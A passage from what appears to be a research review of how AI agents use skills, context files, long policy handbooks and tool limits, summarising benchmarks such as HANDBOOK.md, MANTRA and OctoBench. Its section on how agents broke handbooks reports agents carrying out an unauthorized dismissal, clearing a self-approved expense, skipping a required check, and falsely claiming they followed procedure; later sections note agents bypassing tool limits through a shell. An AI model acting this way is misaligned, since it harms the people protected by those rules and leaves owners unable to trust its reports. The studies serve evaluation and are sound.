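When the available skills suit the task, failure to load them is seldom the main problem. Li, Liu and colleagues found that agents usually opened the skills supplied with a task, and that many of the remaining failures came after that. Agents don't have to load context files, because the harness puts them in the context automatically, but GPT-5.1 mini still took extra steps to search for the file and reread text it already had.

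Choosing from a large library is harder. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, always including the right one. As the library grew, the share of opened skills that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The agents often opened the right skill, but along with many others. The success rate barely changed, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Related skills may have been nearly as useful as the intended one, or the intended one may have contributed little. Because every library contained the right skill, the comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

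Dong and colleagues designed *SkillBuffBench* to measure how much performance an agent loses when it must find the right skill on its own. Each task runs with no skill, with a skill chosen by a person, and with an installed library from which the agent must choose. The gain from the first condition to the second shows how much the skill's content helps, and the drop from the second to the third shows how much of that gain is lost when the agent has to find the skill. The design also turns memory on and off, because notes from earlier sessions can supply the same procedure as a skill. It covers four harnesses and 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which are much newer than the models in the other studies. The November 2026 version has only four tasks and no results yet.

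### Did the agent follow it?

In the context-file studies, the files did change the agents' behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents with context files also ran more tests and read more files. Noncompliance therefore doesn't explain why the files failed to raise success rates, at least for short instructions about tools and tests. Long policies are harder for agents to follow.

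Khatri saw a similar useful change in a repository whose file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the reference pages. Its average working time fell by about 24%, though this comes from only five tasks and Khatri treats it as exploratory. The share of correct solutions did not measurably change.

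Skills leave the agent more to interpret. Jiang and colleagues classified 10.0% of runs with a skill as cases where the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. Often the advice was reasonable, but the agent applied it mechanically or missed a condition. Such a run could still get a high compliance score, since the agent may have carried out every step even though the steps did not suit the situation.

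### Did following it help?

Jiang and colleagues tried to isolate what a written procedure adds to raw experience. They collected earlier runs, some successful and some failed, and turned each set into two documents: a cleaned-up record of what the agent had done, which they call workflow memory, and a skill distilled from that record. Agents then attempted tasks with the record, the skill, or neither.

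Agents succeeded in 61.9% of cases with the skill, 55.9% with the record, and 59.1% with neither. The skill's advantage over the record is 6.06 points, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 11.36. Its advantage over no document is less than three points, since the record lowered the success rate below that baseline. Records include the dead ends and long explorations of the original runs, and agents using them ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, against 4.4% with skills.

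These averages mix good and bad source material. On one set of terminal tasks, Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time with no document, 75.5% with skills distilled from five successes, and 51.6% with skills distilled from five failures. A written procedure also does little if nobody has tested it. On 26 of these tasks, the success rate was 47.7% with a short plan based only on the task's instructions and 79.2% with a skill distilled from earlier runs. Li, Liu and colleagues found that when agents wrote their own skills before starting a task, success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some of those agents never opened what they had written, and others followed confident instructions that were wrong.

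Jiang and colleagues also compared traces to try to establish how skills help. In 65.7% of cases the skill worked as an anchor, giving the agent an order of steps, a set of tools or a list of checks. In only 4.5% did it supply a fact the agent lacked. A language model assigned these labels, so the percentages depend on how well it classified the cases. They may also not apply to skills written by experts. A skill distilled from an agent's own runs can contain little that the agent could not find out itself, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues found that the most useful expert skills included details an agent could not infer, such as quirks in a data source.

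*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) suggests that plans extracted from real work may help agents complete every required step instead of stopping partway. The format alone may not be responsible, because the plans also differed from the alternatives in how many skills and how much evidence they contained.

Anchoring hurts results when the agent would have chosen a better method by itself. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 107 planning problems, such as scheduling surgery or routing vehicles. A hidden checker tests whether a plan obeys every hard rule, then scores its quality. A task passes only if the plan is valid and good enough. GPT-5.4 in Codex attempted the tasks without skills, with four general skills, and with nine skills written by experts.

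| Skills | Easy, passed (%) | Medium, passed (%) | Hard, passed (%) | Hard, valid plan (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.50 | 39.02 | 17.65 | 24 |
| General | 46.88 | 39.02 | 20.59 | 32 |
| Expert | 59.81 | 36.15 | 21.50 | 35 |

Expert skills helped on hard tasks and hurt on easy and medium ones, but the changes in pass rate are small. The gain of 3.85 points on the 34 hard tasks is about one extra task. The number of hard tasks with valid plans rose more, from roughly 8 to 12. The expert figures need some caution because the paper describes one run per condition, yet 59.81% of 32 easy tasks is not a whole number. When the researchers ran a different agent three times under identical conditions, its pass rate on easy tasks had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, more than twice the drop with expert skills.

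The agent opened at least one expert skill on 106 of the 107 tasks, so failure to open them can't explain the mixed results. Expert skills turned eight failures into passes and twelve passes into failures. In the eight gains, the agent ran about 13 more commands than without skills and worked three minutes longer. In the twelve losses, it ran fewer than two extra commands and took almost the same time. The skills seem to have helped when they led to more diagnosis and searching. In one of the losses, the agent without skills let its solver run for 257 seconds and found the best plan for a cycling network. With a skill's guidance, it stopped the solver after about 60 seconds, switched to a rougher method, and produced a plan with 18.6% less value.

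Whether a recommended method helps also depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues found that on 32 of the 87 *SkillsBench* tasks, the same skills raised success in some combinations of model and harness and lowered it in others. With three runs per condition, chance would produce some of these reversals, but one exam-scheduling task shows a plausible cause. Its skills recommend integer programming, an exact method that can be slow and hard to debug. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and timed out in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the same skills. In one of those runs, it switched to a simpler permitted method after its solver process was cut off.

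Li, Liu and colleagues describe the same pattern in the tasks where results got worse in their study. The skill prescribes one correct but demanding method, with no guidance on when to use it or what to do if it fails. They propose that skill writers state how much work a method is expected to take, the limits of its use and a less demanding fallback.

### What added instructions cost

Every instruction takes up context and adds work when the agent follows it. In the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, generated context files raised the cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the other tasks, while developers' files raised it by up to 19%. Most of the increase came from agents running the tests and searches that the files encouraged. GPT-5.2 also generated 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens with generated files. Repository overviews, which are common in these files, did not help agents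 reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

Longer documents do not reliably improve results enough to justify their length. In *SkillsBench*, standard-length skills were associated with a gain of 21.5 points and comprehensive ones with 0.7. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, and tasks with four or more gained 10.1, although tasks that need many skills may be harder. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of length in context files. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) asked agents to rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone. They tried every combination of five kinds of content, such as function descriptions and steps for rebuilding the library, and including all five did not reliably produce better code.

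Chacko and colleagues argue that the fullest guidance in their study was not worth using, even if its gain of 8.9 points was real, because it used about 61 times as many tokens of documentation. That ratio exaggerates the added expense, since documentation is only part of what an agent processes in a run of 17 to 20 minutes. An extra solved task could also easily justify the added text. Average running time was shorter with the fullest guidance, at 17.1 minutes against 20.1, but this difference was not significant either.

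### Does clear feedback make procedures redundant?

Chacko and colleagues propose an explanation for their null result: a skill helps less when the environment gives consistent, structured and fast feedback. If a tool immediately returns a precise error, the agent can correct itself without a document that warns of the mistake. They predict that the same skills would help more if the tools returned raw text, and that gains would be smaller on tasks with immediate checks than on tasks with delayed checks. Text that supplies what the environment can't, such as a convention, should help whether the feedback is good or poor.

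They present this as a hypothesis to test, but *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes the study as "proving" the relationship. The survey also reports more than 120 tasks, but the study had 15.

The weak results in software fit the hypothesis, because a coding agent can run its code and read the errors. They fit the other explanations equally well, namely that models already know how to write software and that context files mostly contain information an agent can find for itself.

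Several other results don't fit the hypothesis well. Chacko and colleagues relied on an earlier version of *SkillsBench*. In the current version, cybersecurity gains 18.9 points, which is above average and the third-largest gain among the eight fields. Those tasks may give poorer feedback than the tools in the 180 runs, but if so, the field of work doesn't reliably indicate the quality of feedback. In *ORAgentBench*, the checker is hidden, so an agent can finish without learning that its plan breaks a rule. The hypothesis predicts a large benefit there, but the benefit was small or negative.

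The failures that skills prevent are also hard to reconcile with it. Jiang and colleagues found that skills cut software environment setup failures, which usually produce an immediate message in the terminal, from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%. Output format mistakes, which an agent may not discover until the final check, fell by a smaller proportion, from 7.4% to 3.2%. Terminal messages are less structured than the feedback Chacko and colleagues have in mind, but this is still the opposite of what one would expect.

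The same skill can help one model and hurt another on the same problem, as in the exam-scheduling case. Feedback from the task can't explain this difference either, and the models' ability to adapt the procedure explains it better. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) supports this explanation, describing expert skills as "a boundary for weaker models but a scaffold for stronger ones". Several models had similar success at the start, and those that could modify and extend the skills they had received improved most after feedback. Feedback made the skills more useful in that setting, whereas the hypothesis treats feedback as a substitute for skills.

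Good feedback may still make some procedures redundant, particularly those that only list errors a tool would report. Testing this properly would require running the same tasks with and without skills, under both structured and raw tool output. Chacko and colleagues propose such an experiment, using tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement.

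## How closely do agents follow long procedures and policies?

A procedure can improve an agent's results even if the agent follows only part of it. Following only part of a policy is riskier, because the rule the agent breaks may be one that protects money or a patient. In recent tests, agents followed most of the individual rules in a long document but seldom followed every rule that applied to a task. In July 2026, the best agent on a test built around company handbooks followed every applicable rule in 36.2% of its attempts.

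### Checking the result or the trace

The simplest tests check the final state after the agent has finished. τ-bench, an older set of customer service tasks, compares the final database with the correct one. This check accepts any route to the right result, which is useful when a task has several good solutions, but it would also pass both of the earlier refund runs. *CXBench* (2026), which scores process separately from outcome, repeats an example from τ-bench in which an agent can process a return correctly without getting the explicit confirmation that the policy requires.

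A final-state check can still catch forbidden actions whose effects remain at the end of the task. In one HANDBOOK.md task, the agent has to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already holds 283 events. The grading program written by Panavas and colleagues checks that the calendar ends with exactly 286 events and that the mailbox and ticket board are unchanged. But a final-state check cannot detect that an agent skipped some reading, because reading does not affect the final state.

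An evaluator has to inspect the trace, including the arguments of each call, to detect a skipped or ignored lookup. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a patient intake task from SOP-Bench, a test of business procedures, in which the agent looks up a patient's insurance status and then enters it in a registration tool. The simulated tool returns the correct output whatever the agent enters, and the scoring program checks only outputs. Agents often entered something other than the status they had looked up and still passed.

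### Success on every attempt

An agent that follows a procedure once may not follow it the next time. Most studies report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Suppose researchers run each of $N$ tasks $n$ times, and task $i$ succeeds $\alpha_i$ times. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, use the estimate

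$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{\alpha_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

A task's contribution to pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. A task with four successes in five runs contributes 0.8 to pass^1, 0.6 to pass^2 and 0 to pass^5.

Two agents can have the same pass@1 and very different values of pass^k. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest, both measures are 50%. If another agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass^5 is about 3%. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it, but the second agent could fail at any task.

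Anand and colleagues saw a milder version of this contrast on customer service tasks for a telecom company. GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost the same pass@1 (48.4% and 49.7%), but their pass^5 scores were 29.0% and 45.2%. With only 31 tasks, the confidence intervals extend more than 16 points either way, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the measure than for ranking the models.

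### Scoring a trace rule by rule

A pass-or-fail score treats one slip the same as complete disregard for the procedure. AgentLTL, the language introduced earlier for its grounding test, allows partial credit. A rule about the trace is called a constraint, and it can combine three kinds of expression:

- **Statements about calls**, such as that the agent called `search` with a certain argument or called it exactly twice.
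- **Temporal operators**, which express order. In $\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$, $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every point" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "now or at some later point", so every search must eventually lead to a citation.
- **Quantifiers**, which apply a rule to every value of some kind in the trace, such as every file the agent opened.

Elkoussy and Perez give each constraint $\kappa_i$ a weight $w_i$. If $G_P$ is the full set of constraints for a procedure and $V$ is the set that trace $\tau$ violates, the compliance score is

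$$C(\tau, G_P) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_{i \in G_P} w_i}.$$

This calculation for the two refund runs with three constraints uses Elkoussy and Perez's weights of 4 for order and 3 for numbers of calls.

| Constraint | Weight | Checked run | Unchecked run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `get_charge` runs on both charges before `refund_charge` | 4 | satisfied | violated |
| `refund_charge` runs exactly once | 3 | satisfied | satisfied |
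| `issue_credit` never runs | 3 | satisfied | satisfied |
| **Compliance score** | | 1 − 0/10 = 1.0 | 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 |

The score depends heavily on the weights, which the formula doesn't specify. An agent that read both records and then refunded the charge twice would score 0.7, higher than the unchecked run, even though the shop would certainly have lost $49.99. Translating a rule into a constraint also takes care. AgentLTL's ready-made `Before` test compares only the first use of each tool, so `Before(get_charge, refund_charge)` would accept an agent that read C1 and never opened C2.

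Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure involving loops, branches and lists. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as `tool_a`, so a model can't guess the procedure from them. A correct run takes 2 to 50 tool calls. The researchers grouped the constraints into six layers: choosing the right branch, using arguments given in the prompt, keeping the whole sequence in order, keeping pairs of calls in order, making the right number of calls, and getting every argument exactly right. The table shows results for three of these layers when no software enforces the rules.

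| Model | Whole sequence in order (%) | Pairs in order (%) | Number of calls (%) | Compliance score | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2 | 76.2 | 98.3 | 0.909 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 0.874 | 43.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0 | 60.3 | 93.2 | 0.831 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2 | 48.9 | 94.3 | 0.789 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3 | 31.2 | 95.0 | 0.735 | 94.4 |
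| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1 | 14.4 | 87.2 | 0.617 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9 | 24.9 | 86.4 | 0.596 | 55.6 |

Of the six layers, every model scored lowest on the order of the whole sequence. The design exaggerates this weakness, because a single call out of place fails the entire sequence. But the models also scored low on the order of pairs of calls, so they did have trouble with order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often send several calls at once when the procedure tells them to wait for each result.

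Following the procedure was only moderately related to getting the right answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the full order in 15.3% of runs but still answered 94.4% of tasks correctly, so most of its violations can't have affected the answer. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the order far more often but answered less than half of the tasks correctly. Calling tools in the wrong order does little harm when they only do arithmetic, but it matters much more when one of the calls issues a refund.

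### Turning a manual into tests

AgentLTL needs somebody to write the constraints or to supply a correct trace from which software can derive them. MANTRA, the system built by Anand and colleagues, produces similar checks from an ordinary written manual:

1. Software splits the manual into sections, and a language model finds the references between them. The software then selects some of the sections. Larger or more scattered selections tend to give harder tasks.
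2. The model writes a task based on those sections, with specific names and quantities.
3. The model writes checks for the trace, such as calls the agent must make, calls it must not make, and the required order.
4. Separately, the model describes the same sections as conditions and effects for each tool. For example, the agent may assign a warehouse picker only if the item is in stock.
5. A solver, which is a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, looks for traces of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the description disagree.
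6. The model judges which of the two is wrong and repairs it, for up to five rounds.

The researchers generated 703 candidate tasks and kept 285, discarding those whose checks and description still disagreed. Since the same model writes both, it could misread the manual in the same way twice. The researchers inspected every task that passed and found no case of this, but found other faults. One check required an agent to treat a diabetic patient with cookies, although another section of the manual listed several other suitable foods. The solver couldn't detect the problem because that section was not in the selection.

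Anand and colleagues ran six models on the 285 tasks, most of them small. Of the 10,895 checks the models failed, 76% involved a call the agent never made, 20% involved a forbidden call, and only 2% involved the right calls in the wrong order. These results differ from AgentLTL's partly because the two studies count errors differently. When an agent skips a required earlier step, MANTRA records a missing call, while in AgentLTL the same omission also violates the required order. AgentLTL's procedures also contain long loops, which give the agent more chances to make ordering errors.

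The missing calls were mostly lookups. In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up the order but not the items, and tried to make the swap every time.

### HANDBOOK.md

The manuals in MANTRA are at most about 50 pages long, and each task draws on a few sections. Panavas and colleagues instead made the agent responsible for a whole handbook. Their 65 tasks are set in ten invented companies and cover finance, HR, insurance, logistics and medical billing.

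Experts in these fields wrote ten base handbooks by adapting real policies. Each task uses an altered version with different rules, such as a new approval limit or a different person who can authorize a dismissal, so an agent that relies on another version it has seen will get important details wrong. The median handbook has 37 pages, and the longest has 124, or about 79,000 tokens. Surge AI, which created HANDBOOK.md, says the policies in τ-bench are three to five pages long.

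A typical request is to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent has 82 tools for working with files, email, chat, calendars, tickets and an online shop, and it makes about 30 tool calls in an average run. In several tasks, the agent should stop, put the case on hold and notify someone.

Grading uses 824 criteria, an average of 12.7 per task. Each is a short program that inspects the files and services after the agent finishes. Of these, 592 check that something required happened, and 232 check that nothing forbidden did. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

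The researchers tested 30 configurations of 20 models, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. Each made four attempts at every task, or 260 in total. These are some of the results from July 2026:

| Configuration | Attempts that met every criterion (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning effort | 36.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 23.5 |
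| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 |
| Grok 4.5, high effort | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3, maximum effort | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.8 |

The highest score on this benchmark was 21.9% at its release in June, and Claude Fable 5 raised it to 36.2% within about a month. The July results don't include later models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so they probably understate what the best agents can do now.

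Many failed attempts missed only one criterion. When the researchers rescored the June models to allow one missed criterion, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort rose from 21.9% to about 46%, and GPT-5.5 rose from 21.5% to about 32%. The two models had nearly identical strict scores, but Opus fell one criterion short much more often.

### How agents broke the handbook

Panavas and colleagues read failed attempts and describe four recurring patterns. They don't report how often each one occurred, so it's unclear which is most common.

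**A request overrides the rule.** A university's handbook bars HR from beginning an involuntary dismissal without written authorization from one of two named people. A vice president who is not one of the two emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in all three attempts the researchers examined. It filed the ticket, arranged the final pay, had the employee's access revoked and announced the departure to colleagues.

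**The agent runs a check and ignores the result.** Another handbook requires a manager to approve any item over $5,000. A junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the item, found the approval message and looked up five user profiles to learn who had posted it. It correctly suspected the analyst, but then decided in its reasoning that the account belonged to the finance controller and cleared the expense.

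**An agent can skip a check and proceed as if it had passed.** A pharmacy's handbook requires any lab results that staff send to an insurer to be from the past six months. The result in the patient's folder was one day too old, as the date in the file's name showed, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file.

**The agent falsely reports that it followed the procedure.** After that submission, Gemini wrote that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure." Nearly every failed attempt ended with a similar claim, often citing the sections the agent had violated. An owner who relies on these summaries to find violations would miss most of them.

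The categories overlap. In one attempt at the dismissal task, GPT-5.5 searched for the written authorization, found none, and went ahead anyway. That fits the second pattern better than the expense case does, since Opus got confused about who had posted the message rather than knowingly ignoring its finding. Surge AI's announcement also uses the expense case as an example of details getting lost during a long task.

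Panavas and colleagues think all four patterns occur because current models treat a handbook as "one more retrieved source whose influence decays with distance", when it should govern every action. Their experiments did not vary the distance between the rule and the action, so this is still a hypothesis. Two of their cases don't support it well. Opus retained the approval rule but lost track of a fact it had looked up much more recently. GPT-5.5 was still taking the authorization rule into account when it searched for the authorization.

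### Other tests of long instructions

SOP-Bench gives agents a business procedure to carry out from start to finish, whereas HANDBOOK.md gives them a request separate from the rules, and they have to work out which rules apply to it. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,411 tasks in 12 areas, including patient intake, dangerous goods and aircraft inspection. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports 2,163 tasks in 14 areas in the public release, so scores from different papers may not cover the same tasks.

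Human experts wrote the procedures, and language models helped refine them and generate the tools and data. The procedures are much shorter than the handbooks (the longest is about 4,500 tokens), but they include irrelevant details, ambiguous steps and redundant tools. With a ReAct agent, Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. Across areas, the best result ranged from 57% to 100%.

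The first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested two types of agent, which had average success rates of 27% and 48%. The tasks and models have both changed since then, so the increase can't be attributed to better models alone. Because of the scoring flaw described in *MENTOR*, an agent could also succeed on SOP-Bench without using the information it looked up.

AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark from Qi and colleagues, tests how well models satisfy the many constraints in instructions written for agents. Anand and colleagues compare it with other benchmarks and note that it uses long documents and checks the process, but relies partly on language model judges for grading.

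*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 217 tasks whose rules come from system prompts, context files, skills, tool descriptions, stored memory and the user. It runs the tasks in the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid harnesses. The tasks average 32.7 yes-or-no checks each, 7,098 in total, and three language models judge each trace.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the eight models, passing 85.6% of checks on average but every check in only 28.1% of tasks. The lowest-scoring model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, passed nearly as many checks (79.8%) but passed every check in only 9.7% of tasks. Results also varied by harness. Opus passed every check in 40.2% of tasks in Droid and 20.0% in Kilo. The models date from late 2025, so these scores are older than those from HANDBOOK.md.

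Ding and colleagues also turned the failed checks from earlier runs into explicit instructions and had four models try again. Full compliance rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, but even the best model reached only 45.6%, so some failures persisted after the models had been told about them.

### What strict grading shows and hides

A strict score falls quickly as the number of rules grows. If an agent had the same independent chance of meeting each criterion, it would need to meet about 92% of the criteria to pass 36% of tasks with 12.7 criteria each. An agent can therefore get most things right and still have a low strict score. Strict scores from different benchmarks also aren't comparable, since an OctoBench task has more than twice as many checks as a HANDBOOK.md task.

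Real failures cluster in some tasks. An agent with an independent 85.6% chance of passing each of 33 checks would pass them all less than 1% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 28.1% of OctoBench tasks. This is encouraging for anyone deploying an agent, provided they can identify the difficult tasks in advance.

Strict grading is also sensitive to mistakes by the grader. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of satisfied checks, a run that satisfied all 33 of its checks would pass about half the time. Ding and colleagues compared their judge with two human experts on about 200 checks. The experts agreed with each other 91.0% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 81.5% of the time on average. OctoBench's strict scores could therefore differ substantially from the true compliance rate, even though the ranking of the models barely changed between judges.

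HANDBOOK.md avoids this problem by using programs, but its final-state checks can be too lenient. An agent that never opened the file could have passed if the lab result at the pharmacy had been one day newer.

A strict score also doesn't distinguish between serious and minor violations. An attempt fails whether the agent dismisses someone without authorization or uses the wrong subject line in an email. Panavas and colleagues say that the missed criterion is often an important control, such as an approval or a hold, but they give no figures. They wrote separate criteria for required and forbidden outcomes, but their published scores combine the two. The rate of forbidden actions would be more useful to most owners.

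### Length, number of rules and reasoning effort

There is little direct evidence that longer documents are harder to follow. Panavas and colleagues list the length of every handbook but do not report scores by length. Anand and colleagues report that the longest manual in MANTRA, a 16,644-word guide to aircraft cabin safety, was not the hardest. All six models had more trouble with short customer service policies, which the researchers attribute to tools with more complicated arguments. This comparison should be treated with caution because the paper lists 43 cabin safety tasks, but the percentages it gives for that area are only possible with 63. Some of the labels may be mixed up.

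Unclear wording may matter more than length. *One Step at a Time* proposes that agents struggle with procedures mainly because the instructions are not specific enough. Nandi and colleagues give an example from a real patient registration procedure, which requires staff to verify insurance in two separate steps but doesn't explain how to do it or why it must be done twice. An agent has only the text, without the experience that helps staff fill in the missing details.

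The number of steps has a clearer effect on whether an agent gets the whole task right than on how well it follows the rules. In AgentLTL, the easiest tasks need about 3 to 10 tool calls and the hardest up to 50. Gemma-4-26B answered 38.9% of the easiest tasks correctly but only 25.0% of the hardest, while Qwen3.5-397B stayed near 99%. Compliance scores typically changed by less than five points. More steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result, even if it follows the same proportion of the rules.

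Ding and colleagues found that most models also complied less often in longer runs, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the exception. They suggest the models lose track of instructions as the context fills up. But harder tasks also take more turns, and an agent that has already made a mistake may need extra turns to recover. A fair test would give agents the same task and rules after different amounts of earlier work.

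More reasoning helps a little. HANDBOOK.md tested ten models at two reasoning settings. The higher setting raised the scores of seven models by 1 to 3 points, made no difference for two, and lowered GLM 5.2's score by 2.7 points. For Claude Fable 5, the gain of two points is five more successful attempts out of 260. The individual differences are too small to be reliable, but most are gains. Panavas and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps an agent draw the right conclusion from relevant facts it has, but doesn't help if it never read them. Even when an agent has the facts, extra reasoning can backfire. Opus was running at maximum effort when it reasoned its way into approving the analyst's expense.

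## Does an instruction keep an agent to its permitted tools?

Limits on tools are easy to check because the trace records every call by name. In the clearest test so far, calls to a coding agent's file-editing tool almost disappeared when the prompt prohibited them. But the agent could still edit any file by running code, so the rule changed which tool it called without limiting what it could do. Other agents have complied less. In MANTRA, the system that turns manuals into tests, a fifth of the failed checks involved a forbidden call.

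### Four ways to limit a tool

The owner of the refund agent has four ways to keep it from misusing `issue_credit`, the tool that adds store credit.

| Limit | What the model sees | If it generates a forbidden call | What it can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the tool | No definition of the tool | The harness has nothing to run | Get the same result through another tool |
| List the tool but reject calls | The definition, then an error after each attempt | The harness refuses it | Try again or switch to another tool |
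| Forbid the tool in the prompt | The definition and the rule | The call runs | Everything, including issuing credit |
| Forbid certain arguments, such as credits over $20 | The definition, usually with the limit | It runs if the limit is only text, and fails if software checks the arguments | Use the tool within the limit, or split a large credit into small ones |

*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) formally distinguishes unloading a tool from forbidding an action. Unloading a tool removes its calls from the set of actions that exist. A rule against an action leaves it in the set but blocks it under stated conditions, as a gate does. Each rejection uses up one of the agent's turns, though the error message can include instructions for what to do instead.

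A shell tool weakens all four limits, because it runs whatever command the model writes. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, point out that most of Claude Code's file tools duplicate shell commands for reading, searching, listing and writing files. Only the Edit tool, which replaces an exact piece of text, is awkward to reproduce. If an owner removes the file-writing tools but leaves the shell, the agent can still write files. If the refund agent had a shell and the payment system's password, it could request the credit without using `issue_credit`. To prevent this, the owner would have to restrict what the shell can access.

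### Restricting coding agents to one tool

Yang and colleagues compared three sets of tools. The first was the agent's usual set. The second removed the file-editing tools but kept the shell and the tools for reading and searching. The third had a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 93 computation tasks and 100 repository tasks from SWE-bench, running each task three times with each set.

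Claude Code has a setting that disables tools at launch. Codex has no such setting for `apply_patch`, its file-editing tool, so the researchers put a directive at the start of the prompt instead. In one round of the repository tasks, Codex logged 344 file-change events with its usual tools, 7 when instructed to edit through the shell, and 4 when instructed to use only `execute_code`. The paper describes both lower counts as under 1% but doesn't give the total. They are 2.0% and 1.2% of the baseline count, so the paper's percentages presumably refer to all tool calls.

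The researchers treat these counts as a bound on registered tool calls, not on behaviour. If the model changes a file with a shell command, the log records a shell command but no file-change event. That didn't matter in this study because the agent had to change files to fix the bugs, and the researchers only wanted to control how it did so. The same count would be useless to an owner who wanted the files left alone.

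The rule was also easy to follow because the agent had a permitted way to do the same work. An agent without such an alternative might call the forbidden tool more often. The two agents also use different models and harnesses, so the study can't show how much better a hard limit would have worked for Codex than the prompt did.

Restricting the agents to `execute_code` had little effect on success. The table compares this restriction with the cheaper of the other two tool sets for each agent and task type.

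| Tasks | Agent | Change in success (points) | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 | −6.7%, not significant |
| Repository | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4%, not significant |
| Repository | Codex | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the changes in success is significant, which is unsurprising because the one remaining tool can do so much. Costs varied because the agents used that tool differently. On repository tasks, Codex combined several lookups in one script and printed only what it needed, making 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and its output grew by 40%. On tasks that Claude Code usually solved with each of the three tool sets, its cost rose by only 4.1%, so much of the increase came from tasks where it struggled with at least one of them.

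Having fewer tools didn't save money by itself. Codex with the shell but no editing tool cost 4.8% more on repository tasks than Codex with all its tools. The researchers warn that the Codex results depend on the model having followed the prompt.

### Irrelevant tools and unanswered questions

The list of tools can affect an agent even when it calls none of them. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 general knowledge questions, first with no tool and then with a tool related to the same subject that could not help answer them. For example, they asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather while offering a tool that looks up the current weather in a city.

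The average share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction that tools are optional and do not limit which questions the model may answer.

| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, irrelevant tool (%) | Called the tool (%) | Correct, irrelevant tool and instruction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
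| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

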